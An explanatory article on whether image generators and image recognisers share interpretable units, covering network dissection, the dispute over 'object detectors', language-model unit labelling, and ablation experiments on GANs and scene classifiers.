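# Shared units between generative and discriminative vision models

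## Image generators, image recognisers and the units inside them

A generative image model, or generator, is a neural network that produces images. A discriminative model takes in an image and outputs a label, such as "kitchen", or a list of numbers that describes the image. Although engineers train the two kinds on different tasks, researchers have found single components, or units, in both whose activity tracks the same visible things, such as trees, doors or a dog's nose.

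An early example comes from *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which examined a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator, trained only to imitate photographs of church exteriors. Some of its units corresponded to trees. The project's web page (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) lists unit 365 of one layer as drawing trees, and other units for domes, grass and towers. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) then found tree units in a classifier trained only to sort photographs into 365 types of scene. Neither network was taught what a tree is, since the generator had no labels and the classifier's labels named whole scenes.

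### Units and activation maps

Both of these networks are convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer holds a stack of grids of numbers, and a separate learned filter computes each grid. One such channel of the layer is a unit, also known as a neuron, and the grid of values that it takes for a particular image is its activation map. To get the value at position *p*, the network takes the numbers in a small window around *p* in every grid of the layer below, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up with a constant and usually replaces a negative result by zero:

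$$a_u(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_u + \sum_{v}\sum_{d} w_{u,v,d}\; a_v(p+d)\Big)$$

Here *v* runs over the units of the layer below and *d* over the positions in the window. The weights are the same at every *p*, so a unit that responds to foliage does so anywhere in the picture.

The scene classifier of the 2020 study takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, each with a map of 14 by 14 values, so each value corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. In a photograph of a church with a tree along the left edge, a unit that responds to trees would have high values in the first few columns of its map and values near zero elsewhere, and a unit that responds to sky would have high values in the top rows. In the church generator, the layer with unit 365 also has 512 units, but their maps are only 8 by 8 and the output image is 256 by 256 pixels. Researchers enlarge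 a map by interpolation to overlay it on the image.

Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and process a list of numbers for each patch. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, again in a 14 by 14 grid. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) uses the neurons in the feed-forward part of each transformer layer as units. Each neuron has one value per patch, so it has an activation map too.

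### How the models learn

These networks are trained on different tasks, but they all learn by adjusting their weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly they are doing at their task.

A classifier learns from images that people have labelled. It computes a score for every category on a fixed list, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so it is small when that probability is close to 1. The scene classifier that Bau and colleagues examined had learned from 1.8 million photographs. It named the right scene for 53.3% of new photographs, compared with 0.27% for random guessing.

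A GAN consists of two networks in competition. In the original design, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) set out in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image. The discriminator *D* receives either a real training image or one of *G*'s images, and estimates the probability that it is real. Training alternates between improving *D* at telling the two apart and changing *G* so that *D* makes more mistakes:

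$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues compared *G* to counterfeiters and *D* to the police. They proved that, if both networks have unlimited capacity, the contest has one best outcome, in which *G*'s images have exactly the same distribution as the training images and *D* can do no better than output ½ for every image.

Self-supervised encoders learn to describe images without human labels, for example by comparing views of the same picture. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, in which two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of a picture. The teacher gets only large crops, which typically cover more than half of the picture, and the student gets small ones as well. Each network outputs a probability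 distribution over a set of categories that nobody has defined, and training pulls the student's distribution towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. Both networks could make the loss small by producing the same output for every image, and DINO prevents this by re-centring and sharpening the teacher's output. Part of the motivation for training without labels was that a label reduces everything in a picture to a single concept from a list of at most a few thousand.

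The masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by predicting missing parts of images. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed a random 75% of each image's patches and passed the rest through an encoder. A small decoder then predicted the pixels of the missing patches, and training minimised the mean squared error on those patches. With so much of the image missing, the network cannot succeed by extending nearby lines and textures. After training, they discarded the decoder and used the encoder to recognise whole images. After further training on the labels of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, the largest version reached 87.8% accuracy on that dataset.

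In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text collected from the internet. A batch of *N* pairs gives *N*² combinations of an image and a text. Training raises the similarity of the two encoders' output vectors for the *N* true pairs and lowers it for the *N*² − *N* false ones. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, giving more than a billion combinations. CLIP has no fixed list of categories, so a user classifies a picture by writing the candidate categories as text and choosing the one whose vector is closest to the picture's.

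Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mixed each training image *x*₀ with random noise *ε* in varying proportions,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

and trained a network to predict *ε* from the mixture, with the squared error as the loss. The step number *t* runs from 1 to 1,000, and *ᾱ*ₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the last mixtures are nearly pure noise. Generation runs backwards. It starts from pure noise and applies the network 1,000 times, and each pass takes away a little of the predicted noise. A unit in such a model therefore has a thousand activation maps for one picture.

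One-step diffusion models generate an image in a single pass. An ordinary diffusion model predicts only the direction of travel at each point on the path from noise to image, so it needs many small steps. The model in *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) learns the average velocity over a stretch of the path, so it can reach the end in one step, and it outputs pixels directly. On ImageNet it scored 2.22 on FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones (lower is better), against 2.30 for StyleGAN-XL, a leading GAN. As in a GAN, each unit has one activation map per image, which makes comparison with a recogniser much simpler.

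### In what sense the objectives are opposite

A classifier maps many images to one answer. The scene classifier takes in 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) and picks one of 365 categories, which is less than nine bits of information. It can discard anything that does not help with that choice, such as the colour of a church door. A generator has to produce the whole image, including details that a classifier could ignore. The GANs that Bau and colleagues studied turn 512 random numbers into 196,608 pixel values.

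This affects how surprising a tree unit is. Every layer of the generator holds all the data that the rest of the network needs to finish the picture, so it must contain information about any visible tree, as Bau and colleagues pointed out in 2018. The open question is whether the layer encodes that information in a few units or spreads it over hundreds. The late layers of a classifier could lack the information, so finding it there suggests that it helps the classifier name scenes.

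The two kinds of unit also differ in timing. A unit in a recogniser responds to an image that already exists, while a unit in a generator acts before the image exists. The 2020 study describes a unit in a kitchen generator that is active where lamp shades appear. It cannot be detecting lamp shades, because it is part of the computation that draws them. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) observe in *Rosetta Neurons* that the two kinds of model connect only through the pixels, which the generator produces and the recogniser takes as input. To compare units, an experimenter records the generator's activation maps while it makes a picture, then feeds the picture to the recogniser.

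Image generators and recognisers are opposites more in the direction of their computation than in their training. A GAN's discriminator is a classifier that labels images "real" or "generated", and the generator learns about photographs only through this classifier. A diffusion network takes a noisy image as input and must extract information about its content to remove the noise. MAE is trained to reconstruct pixels, but it counts as a discriminative model because people keep its encoder and use it for recognition.

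Reconstruction and recognition still place different demands on MAE. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen encoder's output. Its accuracy was 65.5% when the decoder had one block and 73.5% when it had eight. They explain the difference by arguing that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction, so a deeper decoder takes over that work and leaves the encoder's output more abstract.

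Some generators are also trained directly with the help of recognisers. The 2026 one-step model adds a perceptual loss, which compares the activations that the generated image and the true image produce in a trained recognition network. Using the VGG classifier for this loss lowered FID from 9.56 to 5.62, and a variant based on a newer recognition network, ConvNeXt-V2, lowered it to 3.53. If units in such a generator match units in a recogniser, part of the match may come from this training.

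### Superposition

Most units in today's large models do not correspond to anything a person can easily name. Dravid and colleagues distinguish monosemantic units, which respond to one coherent feature, from polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated ones. A common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network with more features to represent than units stores them in overlapping combinations of units.

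Suppose, for example, that a layer has two units and must record three things: trees, ovens and dogs' noses. It can activate unit 1 for a tree, unit 2 for an oven, and both for a nose. This code fails if a tree and an oven appear at the same spot, but that rarely happens, so the network loses little. Unit 1 therefore responds to both trees and noses. A second network might instead activate unit 1 for noses, unit 2 for ovens, and both for trees. Its unit 2 would then respond to trees and ovens, which no unit in the first network does, even though both networks record the same three things.

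### Four meanings of "shared"

When researchers write that a generator and a recogniser share a unit, they can mean any of four things.

A claim that an image generator and an image recogniser share a unit may mean that a unit in each network has the same human label. To assign labels, a segmentation program marks the region that each object occupies in a picture, and the researcher labels each unit with the object whose region best matches the unit's strong activations. Two units can both be labelled "tree" even if the networks never process the same picture, and even if one unit responds mostly to trunks and the other to foliage. This method misses any feature that is not in the program's list of objects.

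In a second sense, units are shared if their responses correlate. *Rosetta Neurons* matches units whose activations rise and fall together over many inputs, comparing them position by position in the same images. This doesn't require naming what a unit detects, so it can also match units that respond to features such as contours and shading. Correlation alone cannot distinguish units that respond to the same thing from units that respond to different things that tend to occur together. For example, a grass unit and a sheep unit might correlate quite well.

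Neither test shows that a network uses the unit, so a third meaning is that the units have the same causal role. Bau and colleagues warned in 2018 that a unit can correlate highly with an object in the output without causing it. To test for causation, they forced units to zero or to a high value and measured whether the object disappeared or appeared. A generator and a classifier have different kinds of output, so the roles of their units can at best correspond. Switching off tree units in a generator should remove trees from the image, whereas in a classifier it should make the network worse at recognising scenes where trees matter, such as ski resorts.

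Finally, two networks may share a subspace without sharing a unit. For example, one network might have a unit for the amount of tree at each position and another for the amount of sky, while a second network has one unit for their sum and one for their difference. Either pair can be calculated exactly from the other, so the networks hold the same information. But if tree and sky vary independently and by equal amounts, no unit in the second network correlates with the tree unit at more than about 0.71. Dravid and colleagues accept that some of what networks have in common may lie in subspaces like this, which a search for matching units will not find.

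## Labelling units by the objects they mark

The simplest evidence that image generators and recognisers share units is that the same labels fit units in both. Researchers assign these labels using network dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Network Dissection* (2017) to study recognisers.

### The procedure

In the version they used in 2020, Bau and colleagues run a large set of images through the network and enlarge each unit's activation map to image size. They then find the value that the unit exceeds at only 1% of positions across all the images, and mark the positions above it. The 1% is an average over the whole set, so the marked region may fill half of one image and be missing from another.

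A separate segmentation network outlines every object, object part, material and colour that it can find in the same images. For each unit *u* and concept *c*, the researchers divide the area where the marks and the outlines overlap by the area that either of them covers. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{P_{x,p}\big[\,s_c(x,p)=1 \ \text{ and }\ a_u(x,p)>t_u\,\big]}{P_{x,p}\big[\,s_c(x,p)=1 \ \text{ or }\ a_u(x,p)>t_u\,\big]}$$

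Here *P* is the share of positions *p* across all images *x* where the statement in brackets is true, *t*ᵤ is the unit's threshold, and *s*꜀ is 1 wherever the segmentation network finds the concept. Each unit gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, or no label if that IoU is below 4%.

The original version used photographs in which people had already outlined the objects. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes this collection, which covers 1,197 concepts, and a stricter threshold of 0.5%. A generator makes new pictures that nobody has labelled, so the segmentation network outlines the objects instead. It makes many mistakes, and its outlines reach an average IoU of only 23.4% against human ones.

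The 4% IoU required for a label is low partly because the threshold limits each unit to marking 1% of positions, which also limits its IoU. Suppose trees cover 4% of the pixels in a set of images. If all of a unit's marks fall on trees, the overlap is 1%, the combined area is 4%, and the IoU is 25%, the highest possible for trees on these images. The maximum is lower for concepts that cover more of the images. If walls cover more than 25% of the pixels, even a unit that marks only walls scores below 4% and gets no label.

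A unit that marked areas at random would score about 0.8% for the same trees, and less than 1% for any other concept. To reach 4%, a unit must have about 19% of its marked area on trees. The cut-off therefore requires a real but loose association, since four fifths of what a "tree unit" marks may be something else. Some labels could still arise by chance, because every unit is tested against more than 1,800 concepts. Chance cannot explain most of the labels, however, because Zhou and colleagues found that random mixtures of a classifier's units match far fewer concepts than the units themselves do.

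### A classifier and a generator under the same test

Bau and colleagues applied this procedure, with the same segmentation network and thresholds, to two networks. One was VGG-16, the scene classifier, and the other was a Progressive GAN that had learned from 2.2 million photographs of kitchens. For the GAN, they compared each unit's activations with the objects in the picture that it went on to produce. These are the results for the classifier's last convolutional layer and for the generator's fifth, each of which has 512 units:

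| | Scene classifier, layer conv5_3 | Kitchen generator, layer5 |
|---|---|---|
| What the figures count | different concepts that match at least one unit | units that match a concept |
| Objects | 51 | 19 |
| Object parts | 22 | 41 |
| Materials | 12 | 1 |
| Colours | 8 | 6 |

The two columns count different things, so 51 and 19 are not directly comparable. However, each unit keeps only one label, so the classifier must have at least 93 labelled units to cover its 93 concepts, more than the generator's 67. The classifier also has more units for whole objects. It is unclear from these figures which layer has more part units, because several units may match the same part.

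Of the 1,452 parts on the list, 1,340 are halves of objects rather than parts in the everyday sense. The researchers split the box around each object into a top, bottom, left and right half, which gave four parts for each of 335 kinds of object. A part unit in the kitchen generator may therefore mark the upper halves of ovens.

The labelled units sit at different depths in the two networks. In the classifier, units in the last convolutional layer match the most object classes, while parts peak two layers earlier, where units match 25 parts and 28 objects. In the generator, which has 15 layers, the number of objects and parts peaks at layer5. This fits the direction of the computation, since the classifier uses objects near the end to identify the scene, while the generator lays out objects first and turns them into pixels in its later layers.

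Unit 150 of the classifier got the label "airplane" with an IoU of 9%. The network was not trained on that label, although five of its 365 scene types, such as "runway" and "hangar", relate to aviation. Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet, whose photographs were not part of the network's training, and classified a picture as an airplane if the unit's highest activation exceeded 23.4. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else.

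Unit 314 of the kitchen generator matches parts of windows. Its peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the finished picture would contain a large window. But the generator also produced large windows when unit 314 was inactive, so other units can probably produce them too.

### Dissecting more generators

The earlier paper on GANs, from 2018, covers more generators and includes a check by people. In a generator of dining rooms, Bau and colleagues found a unit that matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so the unit was not tied to one pattern of pixels. In all, 31 of the layer's 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. In a generator of living rooms, 65 of 512 units matched sofas.

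The IoUs in the 2018 paper look much better than those from 2020, but the two sets are not comparable. In 2018 the researchers chose a separate threshold for every pair of unit and concept:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(a_u > t;\; s_c)}{H(a_u > t,\; s_c)}$$

The ratio divides the information that the unit's marks and the concept's outlines share by the total information in the two together. A unit for a large object can therefore have a low threshold and mark a large area. Under the 1% rule, no concept that covers more than 2.9% of the pixels could reach an IoU of 0.34, and a dining table usually fills much more of a picture than that.

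The labels depended on the type of scene the generator produced. A kitchen generator had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and a conference-room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies. In the living-room generator, the first layer had almost no units that matched an object, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. Units matched objects in layers 4 to 7, and materials, edges and colours from layer 10 onwards.

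Better generators had more labelled units. Bau and colleagues compared three versions of Progressive GAN. Giving the discriminator statistics about how much the images in a batch vary made the pictures more realistic, and units matched over 40% more kinds of objects, parts and materials as a result. Normalising the activations at each pixel then raised the number of matching units by 19%. Labelled units also became more common as training went on. However, the comparison covers only three models, and the measure depends on the quality of the pictures. For example, the segmentation network found "sky" and "ground" in distorted bedrooms generated by an older GAN.

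To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe 512 units of the living-room generator in one or two words, after looking at the images that activated each unit most strongly. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. Dissection gave 154 of these units a confident label, using a cut-off of 5%, and 104 of those labels exactly matched the word people had chosen. Most of the other labels were close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". A second group of raters judged 149 of the 154 labels to be accurate.

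In the five failures, people had seen only the top 20 images, while the program had used 1,000. One unit marked mostly sofas in its top 20 but mostly ceilings in the larger sample. Among the 47 units that people could name but dissection could not, one marked the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture, for which the program had no label.

The check supports the labels only for the 39% of the layer's units that people find easy to name. It does not cover any labels that dissection gave to the other 311 units. An earlier check on the classifier AlexNet was less favourable. Zhou and colleagues report that, in its last convolutional layer, an average of 71% of raters' votes were for accepting the dissection labels, compared with 91% for labels that people had written. In the first layer, the average for dissection labels was 37%.

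### Can the two sets of labels be compared?

The classifier and the kitchen generator in the 2020 study were trained on different photographs. A network trained only on kitchens will not have an airplane unit, whatever its design. The best-known match, between tree units, involves a different generator, which was trained on churches. The results show that both kinds of network can form units for the same object, but not what share of their units would match if both were trained on the same images.

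The two models are also scored on different images, which affects the IoU. Suppose that cabinets fill 30% of the pixels in the generated kitchens and 1% of those in the classifier's photographs. A perfect cabinet unit in the classifier could score 1, while an equally good one in the generator could score no more than 0.033 and would stay unlabelled.

There is good evidence that the training images shape the labels. Zhou and colleagues found more kinds of object among the units of networks trained on scenes than among those of networks trained on ImageNet, where each photograph centres on one object. When they took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their label. A unit that had marked white dogs came to mark waterfalls. When a church generator and a scene classifier both have tree units, this may be partly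 because both sets of training photographs contain many trees.

The training task also affects which units form. Zhou and colleagues dissected twelve early self-supervised networks, which had learned from tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or colouring black-and-white pictures. These networks had many texture units and few object units, and the one that coloured pictures had almost no units for colours. A GAN also trains without human labels but forms many object units, so a lack of labels cannot explain why these networks had so few.

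*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) comes closer to a fair comparison. Its data cover two classifier designs and a generator, BigGAN, each with one version for ImageNet and another for the scene photographs. The researchers asked people to describe, in their own words, the image regions that most activated each of about 20,000 units, including some from DINO. They collected three descriptions per unit, then trained a program called MILAN to write similar ones.

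When MILAN was trained only on classifier units, its descriptions of BigGAN units scored 0.34 for similarity to human descriptions. Training on BigGAN units and testing on classifier units gave 0.27, and training and testing on different units of the same BigGAN gave about 0.5. Descriptions learned from classifiers therefore transfer partly to a generator, but they miss much of what people see in its units. It is unclear why transfer works better from classifiers to BigGAN than the reverse. The number of units hardly explains the difference, since people had described about 10,300 classifier units and 8,700 BigGAN units.

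### The dispute over "object detectors"

Researchers often call units like these "object detectors". Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argued that the units should not be called that. In their view, a detector should respond to most examples of its object and to little else. A unit's strongest activations alone cannot show whether it meets either condition.

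Gale and colleagues' main example is a unit in one of AlexNet's later layers. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, which would make it a butterfly detector by the standard of earlier work. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch pictures in the collection, and 72 of the monarch pictures did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also tried a lower threshold, chosen for the best balance between hits and false alarms, and report that more than 99% of the images above it were not monarchs.

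That last figure is due in large part to the rarity of monarchs, which made up about one in 580 of the images. A unit that responded to just 5% of the other pictures would produce about 36,000 false alarms and at most 1,241 hits. The low hit rate at the strict threshold is harder to discount.

They also tested units that dissection had labelled, including seven "bus" units in a VGG-16 network trained on scenes. The test set was 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them of buses. One of the two best units, with an IoU of 0.15, had an average activation of 132 for buses and 16 for everything else. Of the 100 images that activated it most, 45 showed buses. For the two units at the 4% cut-off, only 12 and 8 of the top 100 images did.

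Gale and colleagues see this as poor specificity. The unit with 45 buses still does 150 times better than chance, since buses were only 0.3% of the images. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a street scene labelled "traffic light" counts as an error even if it contains a bus.

The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues came out two months later and does not cite this criticism, but its airplane test does count hits and false alarms. The result can support either side. If the unit made errors equally often on pictures with and without airplanes, it would exceed the threshold on 14.4% of the pictures without them. Two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are airplanes, so about 99% of the pictures above the threshold would show something else.

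Much of the disagreement is about where to draw the line, which Gale and colleagues accept is a question of terminology. They also accept that the units respond to features that are more common in the named category than elsewhere. This supports the claim that two networks have units with related preferences, but not the claim that either network has a single unit that detects trees. The generator's window unit has the same weakness as the butterfly unit, because it stays inactive for many windows. Gale and colleagues had not yet applied their measures to GANs but planned to.

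The number of units that seem to have a meaning also depends on which images people see. Zhou and colleagues showed raters patches of real photographs, let them accept a texture or a colour as the meaning, and counted 194 of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer as interpretable. Gale and colleagues showed people artificial images, made to activate a unit as strongly as possible, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of people said yes for only 4.3% of the units in the same layer.

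### Labels written by language models

MILAN replaced the fixed list of concepts with free text. Later methods use large pre-trained models to write the labels, and some also run experiments. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes MAIA, a language-model agent that examines the images that activate a unit, then generates new images or edits existing ones to test a hypothesis about what the unit responds to.

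*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels a unit by proposing and testing concepts in a loop. It starts from ten ImageNet labels, five that activate the unit strongly and five picked at random. A language model reads the labels with their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader concept that covers the best three. In one case the loop went from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated the unit more, and then to "physical exercise". On average, about a quarter of the concepts LINE found were missing from the predefined lists.

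Zaigrajew and colleagues measured how often a picture of the labelled concept activates a unit more than a control picture does. For units of DINOv3, a recent self-supervised encoder, the figure was 94% with LINE's labels and 76% with those of two older methods. In a stricter test, they correlated each unit's activation on a set of images with how well its label fits each image, according to a vision-language model. The average correlation for LINE's labels was only 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the network. Better labels have not removed the gap that Gale and colleagues pointed out, since a good label predicts what will activate a unit strongly but accounts for little of how the unit responds to ordinary images.

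Researchers have used these methods more on recognisers than on generators. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE only on recognisers. Its loop has to feed a picture of each new concept to the network containing the unit, so it could not run on a GAN generator without changes. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which gives a vision-language model contrasting examples to improve its labels, uses units from two classifiers and learned features from CLIP.

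Labelling a unit by examining the images that activate it works for both kinds of network. In 2026, Dravid and colleagues took units from diffusion models and recognition models, showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each unit, together with its activation maps, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. GPT-5.4 identified a single feature more often when it was given only a few images. The rate fell as they added images and began to level off at around 20.

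## Switching units off and on

A label does not show that the rest of the network uses the unit. Suppose a generator has a unit that is active wherever a tree will appear, but its weights to the next layer are all close to zero. Dissection would label it "tree", yet the pictures would look the same without it.

Researchers test a unit's role by ablation, which sets its activation to zero, or by insertion, which sets it to a high value. They can do either across the whole activation map or only at some positions. The later layers then run as usual on the altered activations.

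### Measuring the effect on an object

For generators, Bau and colleagues combined the two interventions into one number in 2018. They produced each picture twice from the same random input, once with a set of units *U* forced on and once with the same units forced off. A segmentation network then marked the pixels that showed the object *c*. The average causal effect is the difference between the two shares of pixels, averaged over many pictures *z* and positions *P*:

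$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\big[s_c(x_{\text{on}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\big[s_c(x_{\text{off}})\big]$$

If trees cover 30% of the pixels with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect is 25 percentage points. Bau and colleagues also divided this effect by the share of pixels that the object normally covers, to compare rare objects with common ones.

A high value can come mostly from forcing units on (insertion) or mostly from forcing them off (ablation). For example, forcing twenty units on may add doors while forcing them off would remove few, if other units produce most of the doors in ordinary pictures.

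Objects usually depend on several units, and there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from a layer of 512. Nobody can test them all, so Bau and colleagues gave each unit *u* a number *α*ᵤ between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the intervention acts on it:

$$a_u^{\text{off}} = (1-\alpha_u)\,a_u, \qquad a_u^{\text{on}} = \alpha_u k_u + (1-\alpha_u)\,a_u$$

Here *k*ᵤ is the unit's average activation at positions where the object is present. Because a small change in *α* now changes the picture only slightly, gradient descent can search for the values that minimise

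$$-\,\delta_{\alpha\to c} + \lambda\,\lVert\alpha\rVert_2 .$$

The first term favours a large effect on the object. The second penalises large interventions, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

The search starts from the dissection labels, with each *α*ᵤ set to the unit's IoU for the object divided by the highest IoU in the layer. Half of the positions it samples contain the object, and the other half lack it but would contain it if all 512 units took their high values. Otherwise a search for door units would spend most of its time on sky and grass, where no setting produces a door. At the end, Bau and colleagues kept the 20 largest values and set the rest to zero. They fixed the number at 20 to compare objects and models on equal terms, so it doesn't measure how many units a generator needs to produce a tree.

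### Removing units from a classifier

A classifier produces no pixels to count, so the effect of removing a unit is measured by the drop in accuracy. Bau and colleagues (2020) removed the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier one at a time, without retraining the network, and recorded how much worse it became at telling each type of scene from all the others. The test weights the chosen scene and all the others equally, so guessing scores 50%.

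For "ski resort", the four units whose removal did the most damage were ones that dissection had labelled as snow, mountain, house and tree. The researchers picked these units by the damage alone, so the fitting labels are separate evidence that the network recognises ski resorts by such objects. They then removed units in groups:

| Units left in the layer | Ski resort against all other scenes | Choosing among all 365 scenes |
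|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, it recognises about 63% of ski resort images at a score of 81.4%, and about 7% at 53.5%. Twenty units therefore account for most of this layer's contribution to recognising ski resorts, and very little of its contribution to recognising other scenes.

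Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training photographs and measured accuracy on new ones, so the drop does not come from picking units that happened to matter for the test images. Other scenes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene lowered accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The units that matched an object most closely tended to be important for more types of scene.

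Adversarial attacks give similar evidence without directly forcing any unit on or off. Such an attack makes a network give a wrong answer by changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to see. When Bau and colleagues made the classifier mistake a ski resort for a bedroom, its units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and its units for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 attacked photographs, the units that changed most were the few that mattered most for classifying the true scene or the false one.

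### Removing and adding objects in a generator

The tree experiment used the church generator. Bau and colleagues took the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees, out of 512 in the layer, and set them to zero. Across 10,000 pictures, this removed 53.3% of the tree pixels and left the buildings intact. The units therefore contribute to drawing trees, but the generator still produced almost half of the tree area without them.

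Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator had already computed the parts of the building behind the tree. But the layer they altered has maps of only 8 by 8 values, and most of the network comes after it, so the later layers may instead have filled the gap with a plausible wall once the tree signal was gone. Showing that the generator had already computed the wall would require finding it in the activations before the ablation.

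In conference rooms, the 2018 study removed a set of 20 units for each of five kinds of object and measured how much of the object disappeared over 1,000 pictures. Most of the pixels that showed people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some types of scene, a similar-looking object such as a painting took the window's place.

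Bau and colleagues suggest that how hard an object is to remove depends on how optional it is in the training photographs. A conference room nearly always has chairs, and a bedroom nearly always has a window. But the limit of 20 units could produce the same pattern, because an object that appears in every picture may have more units. The dining-room generator, for example, had 31 table units in one layer, so removing 20 could leave many of them in place. Removing larger sets would help separate the two explanations.

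Switching units on shows how much an object depends on its surroundings. In 2018, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to their typical door values at a single position of the 8 by 8 map. When that position was on a building, a door appeared with a size, material and orientation that suited the wall. In 2020 they repeated the test at every position in 10,000 pictures. Doors appeared often on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and almost never in trees or the sky.

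Bau and colleagues also traced the change through the later layers. The same intervention affected the last layer's features more near a building than near trees or sky, so the later layers can largely cancel a door signal that does not fit the rest of the picture. The researchers left open how the layers do this.

Some units produce flaws instead of objects. For each of the 512 units in one layer, the researchers looked at the ten pictures out of 1,000 that activated it most, and noted which units went with visible distortions. It took about ten minutes to find 20. They then measured the effect of removing these units with FID, short for Fréchet Inception Distance. It passes real and generated pictures through a trained recognition network, Inception, and summarises each set of outputs by its mean *μ* and covariance *Σ*:

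$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated, and lower values are better. Removing the 20 units lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired picture to the original in 72.4% of comparisons, compared with 49.9% for the random removals. The test used 10,000 generated pictures in which the faulty units were highly active, so the improvement applies to the generator's bad pictures and would be smaller for a typical one.

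### How far the two tree units are the same

The classifier can use activity in the tree unit as evidence for many answers about the scene. In the generator, the unit is one of several causes of the tree pixels near its position, and later layers can strengthen or cancel its effect.

These roles have no common scale. The ski-resort figures measure the effect of groups of units, so they do not show how much the tree unit contributes on its own.

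A full causal account of a recogniser's unit must also show that the object itself activates the unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues test this by erasing the labelled object from a photograph with an image-editing model and measuring whether the unit's activation falls. The editing model sometimes leaves part of the object behind or alters something else. It can also change the size of the image, which may lower activations by itself. This test has no direct equivalent in a generator, because there the unit acts before the object exists.

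The phrase "the same unit" is accurate about the units' subject matter but not their function. Beyond the shared label, interventions show that both networks use their tree units in ways related to trees. However, neither role belongs to a single unit, since the clear effects come from removing several at once. A stricter test would take a pair of units that respond alike to the same pictures, remove each from its own network, and check whether the generator loses the object that the classifier stops using. Dravid and colleagues, who match units between one-step diffusion models and recognisers, identify the pairs by correlation, not intervention.

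### Redundancy and unnatural states

Ablation can miss a unit's role if other units do the same job. If either of two units is enough to draw a window, removing one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests units one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing units in groups reduces this problem. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units from the classifier AlexNet one after another, each time choosing the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given scene. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that scene by an average of 28 percentage points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. However, the larger the group, the less a researcher can infer about any single unit in it.

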